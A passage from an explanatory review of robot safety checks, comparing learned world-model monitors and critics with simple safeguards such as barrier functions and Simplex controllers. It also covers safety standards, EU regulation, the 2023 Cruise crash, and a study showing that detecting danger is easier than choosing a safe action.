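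The task for the real arm was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed outside. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recorded movements in each of three conditions, with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed throws that the filters prevented |
|---|---|
| Movements like those in the training data | All four filters prevented many |
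| The arm suddenly jerks the tomato out of the pan | The new filter and UNISafe prevented many, the ordinary filter and ACoFi few |
| Camera images ten steps old | The new filter prevented about twice as many as the next best |

The jerk was an unusual action, so ensemble disagreement could detect it. The old images looked normal, and in Cao and Bansal's example UNISafe's disagreement stayed low. The prediction error stayed high because the images did not match the arm's commands. A high error could come from a wrong model or a faulty camera, and caution is a reasonable response to either.

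These tests give good evidence that measured error can catch mistakes that the other signals miss. But in these tests the error lasted long enough to be useful. With 20 replays per condition, small differences between filters also mean little. Searching the uncertainty set more than doubled the computing time, to about 40 ms per step, which fits within the 67 ms available at 15 steps per second.

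### What the guarantee allows

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. For a run of T steps, the share of misses is at most

target + cap allowance + (max{target, 1 − target} + step) ÷ (T × step)

The cap allowance covers steps on which the error exceeds even the maximum radius. The last term covers the time the method needs to adapt, and it shrinks as the run gets longer. With the simulated arm's settings, a run of 100 steps gives

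0.2 + 0.1 + (0.8 + 0.05) ÷ (100 × 0.05) = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47

The guarantee therefore allows the error to fall outside the uncertainty set on up to 47% of the steps, and even that limit holds with only 95% probability. The settings for the real arm give a weaker guarantee, partly because the researchers had only 30 recordings for calibration.

| Length of run | Misses allowed, simulated arm (95% probability) | Misses allowed, real arm (75% probability) |
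|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 47% | 62% |
| 1,000 steps | 32% | 47% |
| No limit | 30% | 45% |

These are worst cases, and the method's target is 20%. But at 15 steps per second, 100 steps take about seven seconds, long enough to empty a cupboard shelf. The guarantee also doesn't restrict when the misses occur, so all of them could fall in the second when the tomato leaves the pan.

A hit means that the real latent state was in the set that the filter searched. The robot may still be unsafe, because the filter could misjudge that state or have a poor fallback. Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety. They add that the proof assumes new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes, because the calibration recordings may contain no recoveries.

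### Do wrong predictions go with failed tasks?

If measured error is a useful signal, robots should fail more often when their predictions are poor. Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GreenWAM* with a world-action model on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. After each action chunk, they compared the predicted camera images with the real ones. In scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, the model succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the smallest errors and 27% of those with the largest. The errors were informative early on, as episodes with accurate predictions in the first 100 steps succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones.

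In familiar scenes, the link between prediction error and success almost disappeared. The success rate stayed between 86% and 96% except in the 6% of episodes with the largest errors. Sidorov and colleagues examined 20 failures from these scenes and found that in 19 the model had correctly predicted the outcome, including the mistake. It had generated images of the gripper failing to release a block, or of blocks stacked in the wrong order, and the robot then did the same.

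Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, studied two other world-action models. They scored each episode by how closely the predicted and observed latent states agreed, which they call action-state consistency. The score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for the other. However, they calculated these figures only on tasks where successful episodes had higher average consistency than failed ones, so they overstate how well the score would work on a new task.

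On the excluded tasks, such as turning on a tap, predictions tended to be more accurate when the robot failed than when it succeeded. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to what they call background collapse, in which the robot stalls and the model correctly predicts that almost nothing will change. A monitor that used only prediction error would rate a robot frozen in front of the tap as one of its most reliable cases. This matters less for safety than for getting work done, because a stalled robot usually does little damage, but one that stalls while pressing on something could be an exception.

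Ruan and colleagues also wanted to use consistency to choose between actions, but measuring it requires carrying out every candidate action from the same starting point. They instead had the model sample eight futures and chose the action whose predicted future was closest to the average. Task success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% on one benchmark and from 90.2% to 93.0% on the other, differences small enough to be due to chance. This substitute also loses the main advantage of measured error, because it again relies on agreement among predictions.

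### A case where uncertainty did better

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared prediction error with a model's own uncertainty. A technician remotely controlled a two-armed robot that handled cables in a data centre, and the usual failure was a dropped cable. They trained a small world model only on successful runs. For each new run, they smoothed each signal, took its highest value, and flagged the run if that value exceeded a threshold set from other successful runs.

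| Signal | Successful runs classified correctly | Failures classified correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| The model's own uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |

Ward and colleagues suggest that a wide spread of predicted outcomes is a more dependable sign of trouble than prediction error, because a single prediction can be right by luck in a situation the model does not understand. In one failure, the uncertainty rose rapidly while the grippers still held the cable. Prediction error may not give this kind of early warning.

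The test set contained only seven successes and nine failures, so the overall difference is less than one run. Still, the result is a reasonable warning against assuming that prediction error is always the better signal. The two signals probably respond to different problems. In the failure that Ward and colleagues illustrate, the robot began pulling at a cable that was already plugged in, which was unlike anything in the training data. The slippery car was in a familiar situation, but the physics had changed. Uncertainty can reveal the first kind of problem before anything goes wrong, but only measured error reveals the second, so a robot could monitor both.

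### Telling a lost grip from a shadow

A mismatch between what a robot predicted and what it observes does not always mean that something has gone wrong. Generated images contain flaws, a moving arm hides objects from the camera, and a robot can harmlessly place a cup two centimetres from the predicted spot. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, compare the useful kind of mismatch to a foot missing an expected stair, where the lack of contact prompts an immediate correction. They wanted a robot to carry out a long series of actions while its predictions held and to replan when they failed.

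Replanning based only on the distance between predicted and real images did not help. In randomised scenes, robots that replanned whenever this distance grew too large completed about 85% of tasks, compared with 87.4% for robots that carried out all 64 planned actions without checking. Robots with a learned verifier, which also took in the instruction and the remaining actions, completed 88.2%.

In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) tested how well different detectors identified failed episodes and found a similar pattern. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector raised false alarms in 5% of successful episodes.

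| Detector | AUROC | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference between prediction and observation | 0.956 | 68% |
| Difference in image features | 0.944 | 74% |
| Detector that ignores the prediction | 0.951 | 74% |
| Learned comparison of prediction and observation | 0.992 | 97% |

The raw differences worked no better than a detector that never used the prediction. The learned comparison did much better because its training included failed and deliberately disturbed movements, so it could learn which mismatches mattered. That also means it may miss kinds of failure its training did not cover.

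Catching a failure was much easier than repairing it. Qin and colleagues used each alarm to generate a corrective instruction, such as to pick up a dropped bottle. Across 4,000 episodes, this raised the task success rate from 97.85% to 98.10%, a gain of ten successes.

The comparison should also take account of what the robot was trying to do. If a cup moves, for example, the monitor needs to know whether the robot was supposed to be moving it. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) used a separate world model to predict the effect of the commands the robot was carrying out, and combined the errors over several steps because a single mismatch is weak evidence. With the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of episodes, the monitor caught 77.9% of failures in time to respond. A version that did not receive the commands caught 48.6%, and one that received the wrong commands caught 37.9%.

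Using these alarms to decide when to replan raised average task success in simulated kitchens to 31.5%, from 27.6% when replanning about as often at fixed intervals. The statistical guarantee in *CheckVLA* covers only false alarms, not the share of failures the monitor catches.

### What a small error can hide

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive. It uses the errors of the last few steps as a guide to the next one, which works if the cause of the errors persists, as a slippery floor or a delayed camera does. If a mug sticks to the shelf before it jerks free, the robot may get a useful warning while the mug is stuck, but if the handle snaps suddenly, the first large error comes with the accident. With the bag of sweets, the filter can help only if the error grows before the yank has gone too far.

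A correctly predicted accident, such as the bowls falling, produces no prediction error. The 19 failures in *GreenWAM* are real examples, although most were botched tasks rather than dangerous failures. Cao and Bansal's filter can still handle such cases because, when the error is small, it behaves much like an ordinary latent safety filter and can block an action that its world model predicts will end badly.

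The "observed" latent state is also not fully independent of the prediction. In Cao and Bansal's system, the encoder computes it from both the new camera image and the world model's prediction. If the image is ambiguous, perhaps because the arm hides a bowl, the encoder may use the prediction to fill in the missing information. The two states will then agree, so the error will be smallest where the camera provides the least information.

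An encoder can also omit the same object from both the predicted and the observed state. With the encoder that dropped the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze, the two could match perfectly while the ball rolled towards the block, and the error would appear only when the ball bounced off. Liu and colleagues use an encoder separate from the policy, which prevents the policy's training from distorting the monitor, but the prediction and the observation still pass through that one encoder. Ward and colleagues note that their monitor inherits unknown biases from its ready-made image encoder. To detect an object that the encoder omits, the robot would need a measurement that bypasses the encoder, such as a force or distance reading.

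## The case for a separate safeguard

Engineers who argue for a separate safeguard accept that a learned check can prevent many accidents, but they want a last line of defence that works when the check is wrong. They want all of it to be as independent of the learned model as a force or distance sensor is, and to share as little as possible with the software it guards.

### When two checks share a blind spot

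A policy and its monitor often learn from the same recordings. If none of them shows a glass bowl behind a mug, the policy may push the mug into the bowl, and the monitor may predict that nothing will break. Planning can make this worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A robot that searches hundreds of plans for the best predicted outcome is in effect searching for its model's mistakes, and a check that uses the same model will miss them.

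A backup check helps only if it catches hazards that the learned check misses:

P(both miss) = P(learned check misses) × P(backup misses, given that the learned check has missed)

Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 hazardous actions, and each check misses 100 of them (the figures are invented).

| | Unrelated misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the learned check | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the backup | 100 | 100 |
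| Missed by both | 10 | About 80 |

In the right-hand column, 80 of the hazards involve an object that neither check represents, so both checks miss all 80. Each check also misses 20 other hazards, but these misses are unrelated and rarely coincide. An engineer who tested the checks separately would measure a 10% miss rate for each in both columns and expect 10 accidents, but there would be 80 in the right-hand column.

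Even a weak correlation matters. If both checks have miss rate *p* and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.9%.

Results from WAtcher are consistent with shared failure but don't establish it. Safe-Guard missed 7.5% of the hazards in new recorded windows but 18% of the hazardous chunks that the policy proposed. If sharing a network with the policy were the cause, the miss rate should have risen less for a monitor with its own world model. But in tests by Shan and colleagues, the miss rate of the monitor modelled on ContactGuard also roughly doubled, from about 14% to 30%. Both monitors may share gaps in their training data with the policy, or the policy's own hazards may be harder to spot. Both also raised fewer false alarms on the policy's proposals, so part of the increase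 in misses may come from the monitors raising fewer alarms overall.

Some monitors share much more with the policy because they read its internal features. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) explains that these features can signal a failure before it is visible in the scene, but that engineers have to refit the monitor for every policy. On Shan and colleagues' recorded windows, a monitor of this type had a balanced accuracy of 81.8%, about ten points below Safe-Guard, which reads no policy features. But sharing can also help, since the policy's own video component was a slightly better check than a separately trained world model. Average accuracy isn't enough to choose between shared and separate monitors, because it doesn't measure how often a monitor is wrong in the same situations as the policy.

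Engineers traditionally protect against faults by duplicating components. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), duplication leaves learned components exposed to the faults they share, while using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor reduces those shared faults. A second camera network trained on the same images would be a poor backup for the first. A distance sensor and a few lines of code would probably be a better backup, even if they caught fewer hazards on their own.

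### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to replace control software while a system was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the work but comes with no guarantee of safety. In a modern robot, this could be a VLA policy.
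- A safe controller is simple and handles only dangerous situations.
- A monitor decides which of the two controls the machine.

With a separate safeguard, nobody has to prove that the high-performance controller is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the safeguard's purpose as limiting the controller's authority, so that the controller acts only while the conditions for safety hold.

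In the cupboard, the safe controller might keep the grip closed and slowly draw the arm back along the path it took in. The monitor would have to switch to this controller while the retreat could still succeed, before the kind of point of no return that latent safety filters estimate. A Simplex design relies on a recovery that someone has analysed mathematically, whereas a latent safety filter relies on one that a network learned in imagination.

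A safe controller's certified region of attraction is the set of states from which it can provably recover. If this region is small, the monitor has to interrupt the policy often, even when nothing is wrong. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this by giving a mobile robot several safe controllers and calculating their regions for the current context as it drives. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and when a controller that had learned by imitation was in charge. However, the robot's task was to follow a path, for which engineers can write down the equations of motion, and nobody has comparable equations for an open bag of sweets.

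A separate safeguard could also let engineers retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this promise "separation" and argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for it. One seemingly obvious condition is that the safeguard must not take its inputs from the policy, because a new policy could then change how the safeguard behaves. Monitors that read policy features do not meet this condition.

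### Barrier functions and fixed limits

A control barrier function adjusts the policy's command instead of replacing the policy. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. As h approaches zero, its permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so a robot that starts on the safe side never crosses the edge. At each moment, the filter selects from the commands that satisfy this rule the one closest to the policy's proposal.

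For a hand near a bowl, let h be the distance to the bowl minus a margin of 5 cm, and let α be 2 per second. The hand may then approach the bowl at no more than 2h metres per second. If the policy proposes 0.3 m/s straight towards the bowl, the filter does the following:

| Distance to bowl | h | Highest approach speed | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.25 m | 0.50 m/s | Passes the command unchanged |
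| 15 cm | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | Slows the hand to 0.20 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0 | 0 | Stops the approach |
| 3 cm | −0.02 m | −0.04 m/s | Moves the hand away at 0.04 m/s |

A movement that keeps the same distance from the bowl doesn't change h, so the filter doesn't alter it. The example assumes that the hand can change speed instantly. A real hand that moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop, so a usable barrier has to include the braking distance.

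*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier of this kind to a VLA policy, covering the whole arm and anything in its grip. On SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with added obstacles, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2% without retraining the policy, and the robot also completed more tasks. This is a larger improvement than most learned checks have shown, although the benchmark measures the hazard that the filter was built to prevent. Because the filter computes its barrier from the robot's perception data, it can correct a policy that would hit a bowl the robot has detected, but not one that would hit a bowl missing from that data.

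Jäger and colleagues mention another drawback of safety filters, chattering, in which the filter's corrections switch rapidly back and forth. An arm that shakes at the edge of its permitted zone could spill what it is carrying.

Fixed limits on speed and force need no information about the scene, so they hold even if every camera fails. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², so an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg carries 5 joules at 1 m/s and about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. But the limits only make a collision milder, and they slow the robot all the time, even though few moments are dangerous.

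### What geometry misses

Defenders of learned checks reply that most of these safeguards protect against contact, but many household accidents have other causes. The geometric check in WAtcher's simulated trials, for example, prevented few falls. Speed limits have the same gap, since a bag of sweets held upside down will spill at any speed.

Other hazards depend on what an object is. WAtcher gives the example of a knife moving towards a person's hand, a danger that no threshold on contact captures. An engineer could add a rule that knives must stay 20 cm from people, but the robot would then need a learned model to recognise the knife and the person.

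Even a pure collision filter needs to know which object the robot is supposed to touch. If it treated every object as an obstacle, the robot could never pick anything up, so it has to exempt the mug the robot is reaching for. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) takes this information from the policy's attention, the part of the network that weights different regions of the image. At every step, the filter identifies the policy's target and removes it from the list of obstacles. This is efficient because the policy computes its attention anyway, but it reintroduces shared failure. If the policy mistakes a wine glass for the mug, the filter could stop protecting the glass.

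This reply shows that simple rules are incomplete, but not that a learned check can replace them. The two approaches catch different accidents, and a robot can use both. A serious hazard that only a learned model can recognise is harder to handle. Designers then have to either rely on the model or keep the robot away from the hazard, for example by not letting it handle knives near people.

### What safety standards ask for

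Standards for industrial machines set numerical limits on how often a protective function may fail. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems, ranks these functions by performance level. At level d, a function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, required level d by default. The 2025 edition has more detailed requirements for individual safety functions, so the required level depends on the function, but level d is still a reasonable benchmark.

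| | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Performance level d | Below 0.000001 | Dangerous failures per hour |
| IEC 61508, safety integrity level 2, rarely used functions | 0.1% to 1% | Failures per demand |
| Safe-Guard on recorded windows | 7.5% | Misses per hazardous action |
| Safe-Guard on the policy's own proposals | 18% | Misses per hazardous action |

A rate per hour and a rate per hazardous action can be compared only if it is known how often hazardous actions arise:

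missed hazards per hour = hazardous proposals per hour × miss rate

With a miss rate of 7.5%, hazardous actions go uncaught less than once in a million hours of movement only if the policy proposes them less than once in 75,000 hours. With a miss rate of 18%, the policy must propose them less than once in 180,000 hours, or about 20 years of continuous movement. In Shan and colleagues' simulated trials, the unchecked policy caused a hazard in more than a quarter of attempts.

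IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, also has a scale in failures per demand, which looks closer to a miss rate. That scale is for functions needed no more than once a year, such as a relief system in a chemical plant. A robot's action check may be needed many times a day, so the scale may not apply to it, although Safe-Guard's 7.5% would fall within the lowest level, which allows failure on 1% to 10% of demands.

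The figures also measure different events. Many of Safe-Guard's hazards were dropped blocks in a simulator, while the standards mainly address injuries. The standards' failure rates mostly describe hardware that breaks, such as a relay that sticks, and separate rules on design and testing cover software errors. A network that fails to detect a knife has not broken in that sense, so Safe-Guard could run on a computer that met level d and still miss 18% of hazards.

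Engineers can estimate the failure rate of relays and sensors from data on each part. A learned check has no such parts, so the evidence has to come mostly from testing. A robot would have to run for about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once per million hours. The need for so much testing is the main practical argument for a small safeguard that people can analyse.

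Guidance on AI allows both designs. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI inside a safety function as well as conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The report is only advisory, as the testing company Nemko points out. The report's planned successor, TS 22440, also covers both, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a draft of Part 3 of TS 22440, which gives worked examples, in April 2026.

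The robot standards also have gaps. ISO 10218 now includes force and pressure limits for robots that work next to people, according to the website Humanoid Liability. But those limits concern contact with the robot, and the standard does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that key standards are adapting more slowly than the technology.

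### Safety components that learn in European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*. As adopted in 2023, it requires an outside body to assess a short list of products before sale, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is unclear whether this covers a network such as Safe-Guard, which stops learning before anyone uses it.

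The AI Act would have added duties on matters such as data quality and cybersecurity, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, says that manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

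Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard cannot create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Most of those standards also don't exist yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

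The law therefore doesn't settle whether a safeguard should be learned or simple. A manufacturer who wants to rely on a learned one will have to justify it with little established guidance.

### When stopping is the wrong response

All of these designs need a safe action to switch to. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, that action is usually to stop. The motors lose power and brakes lock the joints. But a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 90 cm above the ground, a fall releases up to about 530 joules, roughly a hundred times the energy of the moving arm in the earlier example.

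When ISO received the proposal for ISO 25785-1, none of its safety standards covered industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. The new standard was still a committee draft under consultation in mid-2026. According to ISO's summary, it covers only workplaces closed to the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid that fetches mugs in someone's kitchen.

Novanta, which is helping to draft the standards, identifies the central difficulty in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* as designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability. An ordinary emergency stop can work by cutting power, which needs no software. A humanoid has to keep balancing until it has sat down or knelt, so its balance controller is part of the safeguard and must be as dependable as the rest of it. If that controller is faulty, the robot may have no safe action left.

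A crash in San Francisco shows how a fallback can also cause harm in wheeled vehicles. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

In a technical report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the engineering firm Exponent attributes the second movement to an error in locating the impact. The car's collision detector relied on object tracking from just before the impact, when the car's body hid all but the pedestrian's raised leg from the laser sensors, and the tracked position was wrong. The detector therefore classified the impact as a side collision, which called for pulling over, when a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency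 stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from detecting that it could stay there.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The components worked as designed, but the design made the collision detector depend on tracking that had already lost the pedestrian. The part of the system that chose the fallback therefore relied on the same faulty information as the part that drove, so the two failed together even though the system had no world model.

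The car stopped because of a much cruder signal. Its rear left wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and this mismatch triggered a degraded mode that ended the movement. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 30 metres. The wheel sensors could not detect a person, but they did not depend on the cameras, the lasers or the map.

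The industry calls the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which need not minimize risk. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump in traffic, but it is terrible when someone is under the car. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff to move after it had probably hit a pedestrian. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

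In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles because it could make a car try to pull over after a crash when it should not, according to NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator. A simple rule that the car stays put after any impact until a person has checked the scene would have prevented the incident behind the recall, in which a car dragged a pedestrian, but it would also sometimes leave a damaged car in moving traffic.

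## Whether a learned model can pick out the safe action

The Cruise taxi detected that it had hit something and then took the wrong action. A robot's safety check can fail in the same way if it detects a dangerous situation but can't identify which action is safe.

The importance of picking out the safe action depends on what the check is for. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of software that checks robot policies, separates systems that score several candidate actions from systems that monitor the action the policy has already chosen. A monitor can be useful just by recognising danger, as long as the robot has a good fallback, but a system that chooses between actions has to tell the candidates apart within a single situation.

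### A high score without seeing the action

A critic is a network that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm. Suppose a critic has no access to the action and scores only the situation. In this invented example, the robot can pull the mug out in ten ways in each of two situations:

| Situation | Safe pulls | Harmful pulls | Critic's risk score for every pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug alone on the shelf | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
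| Mug wedged between two bowls | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

Pooled AUROC compares every harmful pull with every safe one, whichever situation they come from, which makes 100 pairs here. The critic scores the harmful pull higher in 81 pairs, the same in 18 and lower in one. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is a high 0.90. But within either situation it gives all ten pulls the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5. In the situation with only one safe pull, a robot that used this critic to choose between the bowls would find that pull a tenth of the time.

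A critic can also have a poor pooled AUROC and still pick out the safe action. Suppose a second critic gives the lone mug's safe pulls 0.6 and its harmful pull 0.8, and gives the wedged mug's safe pull 0.1 and its harmful pulls 0.3. It wrongly rates the lone mug as the more dangerous situation, and its pooled AUROC is 0.19, far worse than guessing. Yet the lowest score in each situation always belongs to a safe pull, so a robot that chose the lowest-scoring pull would never do harm. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that only the differences between candidates' scores matter when choosing among them, so an error that shifts them all equally doesn't affect the choice. As a monitor with a threshold of 0.5, however, the second critic would be terrible, because it would block every pull of the lone mug and allow every pull of the wedged one.

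Published scores are usually pooled across situations, and some are high largely because the model can tell which situations are dangerous. The model that Zhong and colleagues used to rank actions had a pooled AUROC of 0.88 for collisions. A version that did not use the action still reached 0.84.

### An exact simulator as the world model

In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) measured the two abilities separately. The experiments used three VLA policies (π<sub>0.5</sub>, π<sub>0</sub>-FAST and SmolVLA) on simulated tasks, mostly from LIBERO. Each policy outputs half a second of movement, and the robot carries out the first half of that movement before querying the policy again. The policies are partly random, so querying one 16 times in the same situation gives 16 different candidate movements.

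An episode counted as unsafe if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 5 mm, pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, hit itself, or tilted a carried object too far.

Bolla first gave the robot the best world model possible, an exact copy of the simulator it was acting in. At each decision, the filter did the following:

1. It ran the policy's first choice in the copy. If nothing went wrong, the robot carried it out.
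2. Otherwise, it ran the other 15 candidates and picked the one with the fewest violations.
3. If all 16 were unsafe, it also tried two fallbacks, a lift of about 2 cm and a lift combined with a small move away from the nearest uninvolved object. It used one of them if that reduced the violations.

The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points across seven combinations of policy and task set. The task sets came from LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions. The filter rarely replaced the policy's first choice. With π<sub>0.5</sub>, it did so at 3.6% of decisions on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks and 4.9% on the LIBERO-10 tasks.

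On LIBERO-10, the share of π<sub>0.5</sub>'s episodes that were safe rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. Its task completion rate fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62% to 81.5%. On three kitchen tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, safety rose by 30.8 points. That figure deserves less weight because most of the gain came from a coffee-mug task that the policy almost never completed.

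So lookahead makes these policies safer when the predictions are perfect. With the same candidates and selection rule, no learned model could predict better than this perfect one.

### Learned models in the same situations

Bolla then trained six critics on the simulator's labels for all 16 candidate actions at each of 46,202 decisions. Five received the candidate action along with the objects' exact positions, the policy's internal features or camera images. The sixth received only the situation.

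On new layouts, the five critics had pooled AUROCs from 0.778 to 0.864. The critic that received no information about the action matched the best of them, at 0.864.

The more informative measure compares candidates from the same decision, using only *contested* decisions, where some candidates are safe and others are not. On 289 of these, the five critics scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely above chance. Training one of them to rank candidates did not help. When the policy's first choice was unsafe but a safe candidate existed, the best critic found a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% expected from a random pick and 100% for the exact simulator.

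Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. A network trained to predict how objects move reached 0.571, and a latent world model scored about 0.45. Bolla also tested Cosmos Policy, one of the models that Xu and colleagues found to be too optimistic. Its predictions of where disturbed objects would end up had a median error of 6.5 mm, worse than the 5.8 mm from assuming that nothing moves. At 26 contested decisions, choosing by its predicted images led to a safe action 42% of the time, compared with 34% by chance. Using images of the real outcomes raised this only to 65%, so some of the shortfall comes from judging safety by where objects are. An action can leave every object in place and still press too hard or tilt a cup.

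### How accurate the robot's picture must be

The simulator also provides the exact position of every object, which no real robot has. Bolla added random errors to the positions of objects the robot was not touching and watched how the two abilities declined.

As position error increased, the simulator failed at choosing safe actions much sooner than at detecting dangerous ones. In recorded decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, with a median position error of 2.35 mm, it still distinguished dangerous first choices by the policy from safe ones (AUROC 0.95), but it picked a safe alternative only 61% of the time, down from 100%. This is plausibly because a crowded scene remains dangerous even if each bowl is a few millimetres out of place, while the paths of two candidate actions from the same policy may be only millimetres apart where they pass a bowl. A small error can then reverse which of them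 touches it.

With the filter running, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10, although the second figure is uncertain. Part of the loss occurs because the error can make an object appear to have already moved more than 5 mm. The filter then treats that limit as broken and can't raise a new alarm about it. Without this effect, the losses were 39% and 21%.

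Position estimates from camera images did more harm than their typical error suggests. Bolla trained a network to make these estimates. Its median error for uninvolved objects was 0.56 mm, but one error in ten exceeded 3.4 mm. The safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial was 6.5 points smaller than with random errors of about the same median, which is a large loss given that the gain with the exact simulator was 11.5 points. The network was less accurate for objects the robot was handling, and at a quarter of decisions its errors made the filter treat a limit as already broken.

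FoundationPose, a ready-made system for locating objects, had median errors below 1.3 mm on LIBERO-Spatial. But in the 26 recorded decisions where exact positions had led to a safe choice, its estimates preserved that choice only 31% of the time. A low median error is therefore not enough evidence that a position estimator will preserve safe choices.

Accurate positions aren't enough either. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction reduced the rate of safe choices to between 64% and 69%, a bigger drop than a position error of more than 9 mm caused.

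### When no candidate is safe

Even a model that ranks actions perfectly can't pick a safe one if none of the candidates is safe. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* treats this as a separate source of failure, which it calls coverage. Among decisions where π<sub>0.5</sub>'s first choice was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe in 43% of cases on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10.

Drawing more samples doesn't fix this, probably because one policy tends to repeat the same mistake. Going from 16 candidates to 64 removed only about a quarter of the cases where every candidate was unsafe. Changing the situation before resampling worked much better. At 106 decisions where all 16 candidates were unsafe, resampling immediately produced a safe candidate 6% of the time, compared with 66% after holding the arm still and 76% after moving it.

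Bolla also ran each half of the filter on its own with π<sub>0.5</sub>. The gains below are calculated from the reported differences between each half and the full filter.

| Version of the filter | Safety gain, LIBERO-Spatial | Safety gain, LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among candidates, no fallbacks | about 6 points | about 14 points |
| Uses fallbacks, never another candidate | about 11 points | about 20 points |
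| Full filter | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |

The gap between the last two rows is within the margin of error. Once the robot can lift its hand out of danger, choosing among the policy's other proposed actions adds little to safety. That choice may still help with the task, since the version with only fallbacks lowered task success on LIBERO-10 by 7 points and the full filter lowered it by 5.

The exact simulator tested each lift before the robot made it, and rejected lifts that would not reduce the violations. Bolla did not test a learned detector with an unchecked lift, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot needs only a danger detector and a standard escape move. In a cupboard, a lift might drive the mug into the shelf above, and some robots can't even stop safely.

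### Why other learned checks look better

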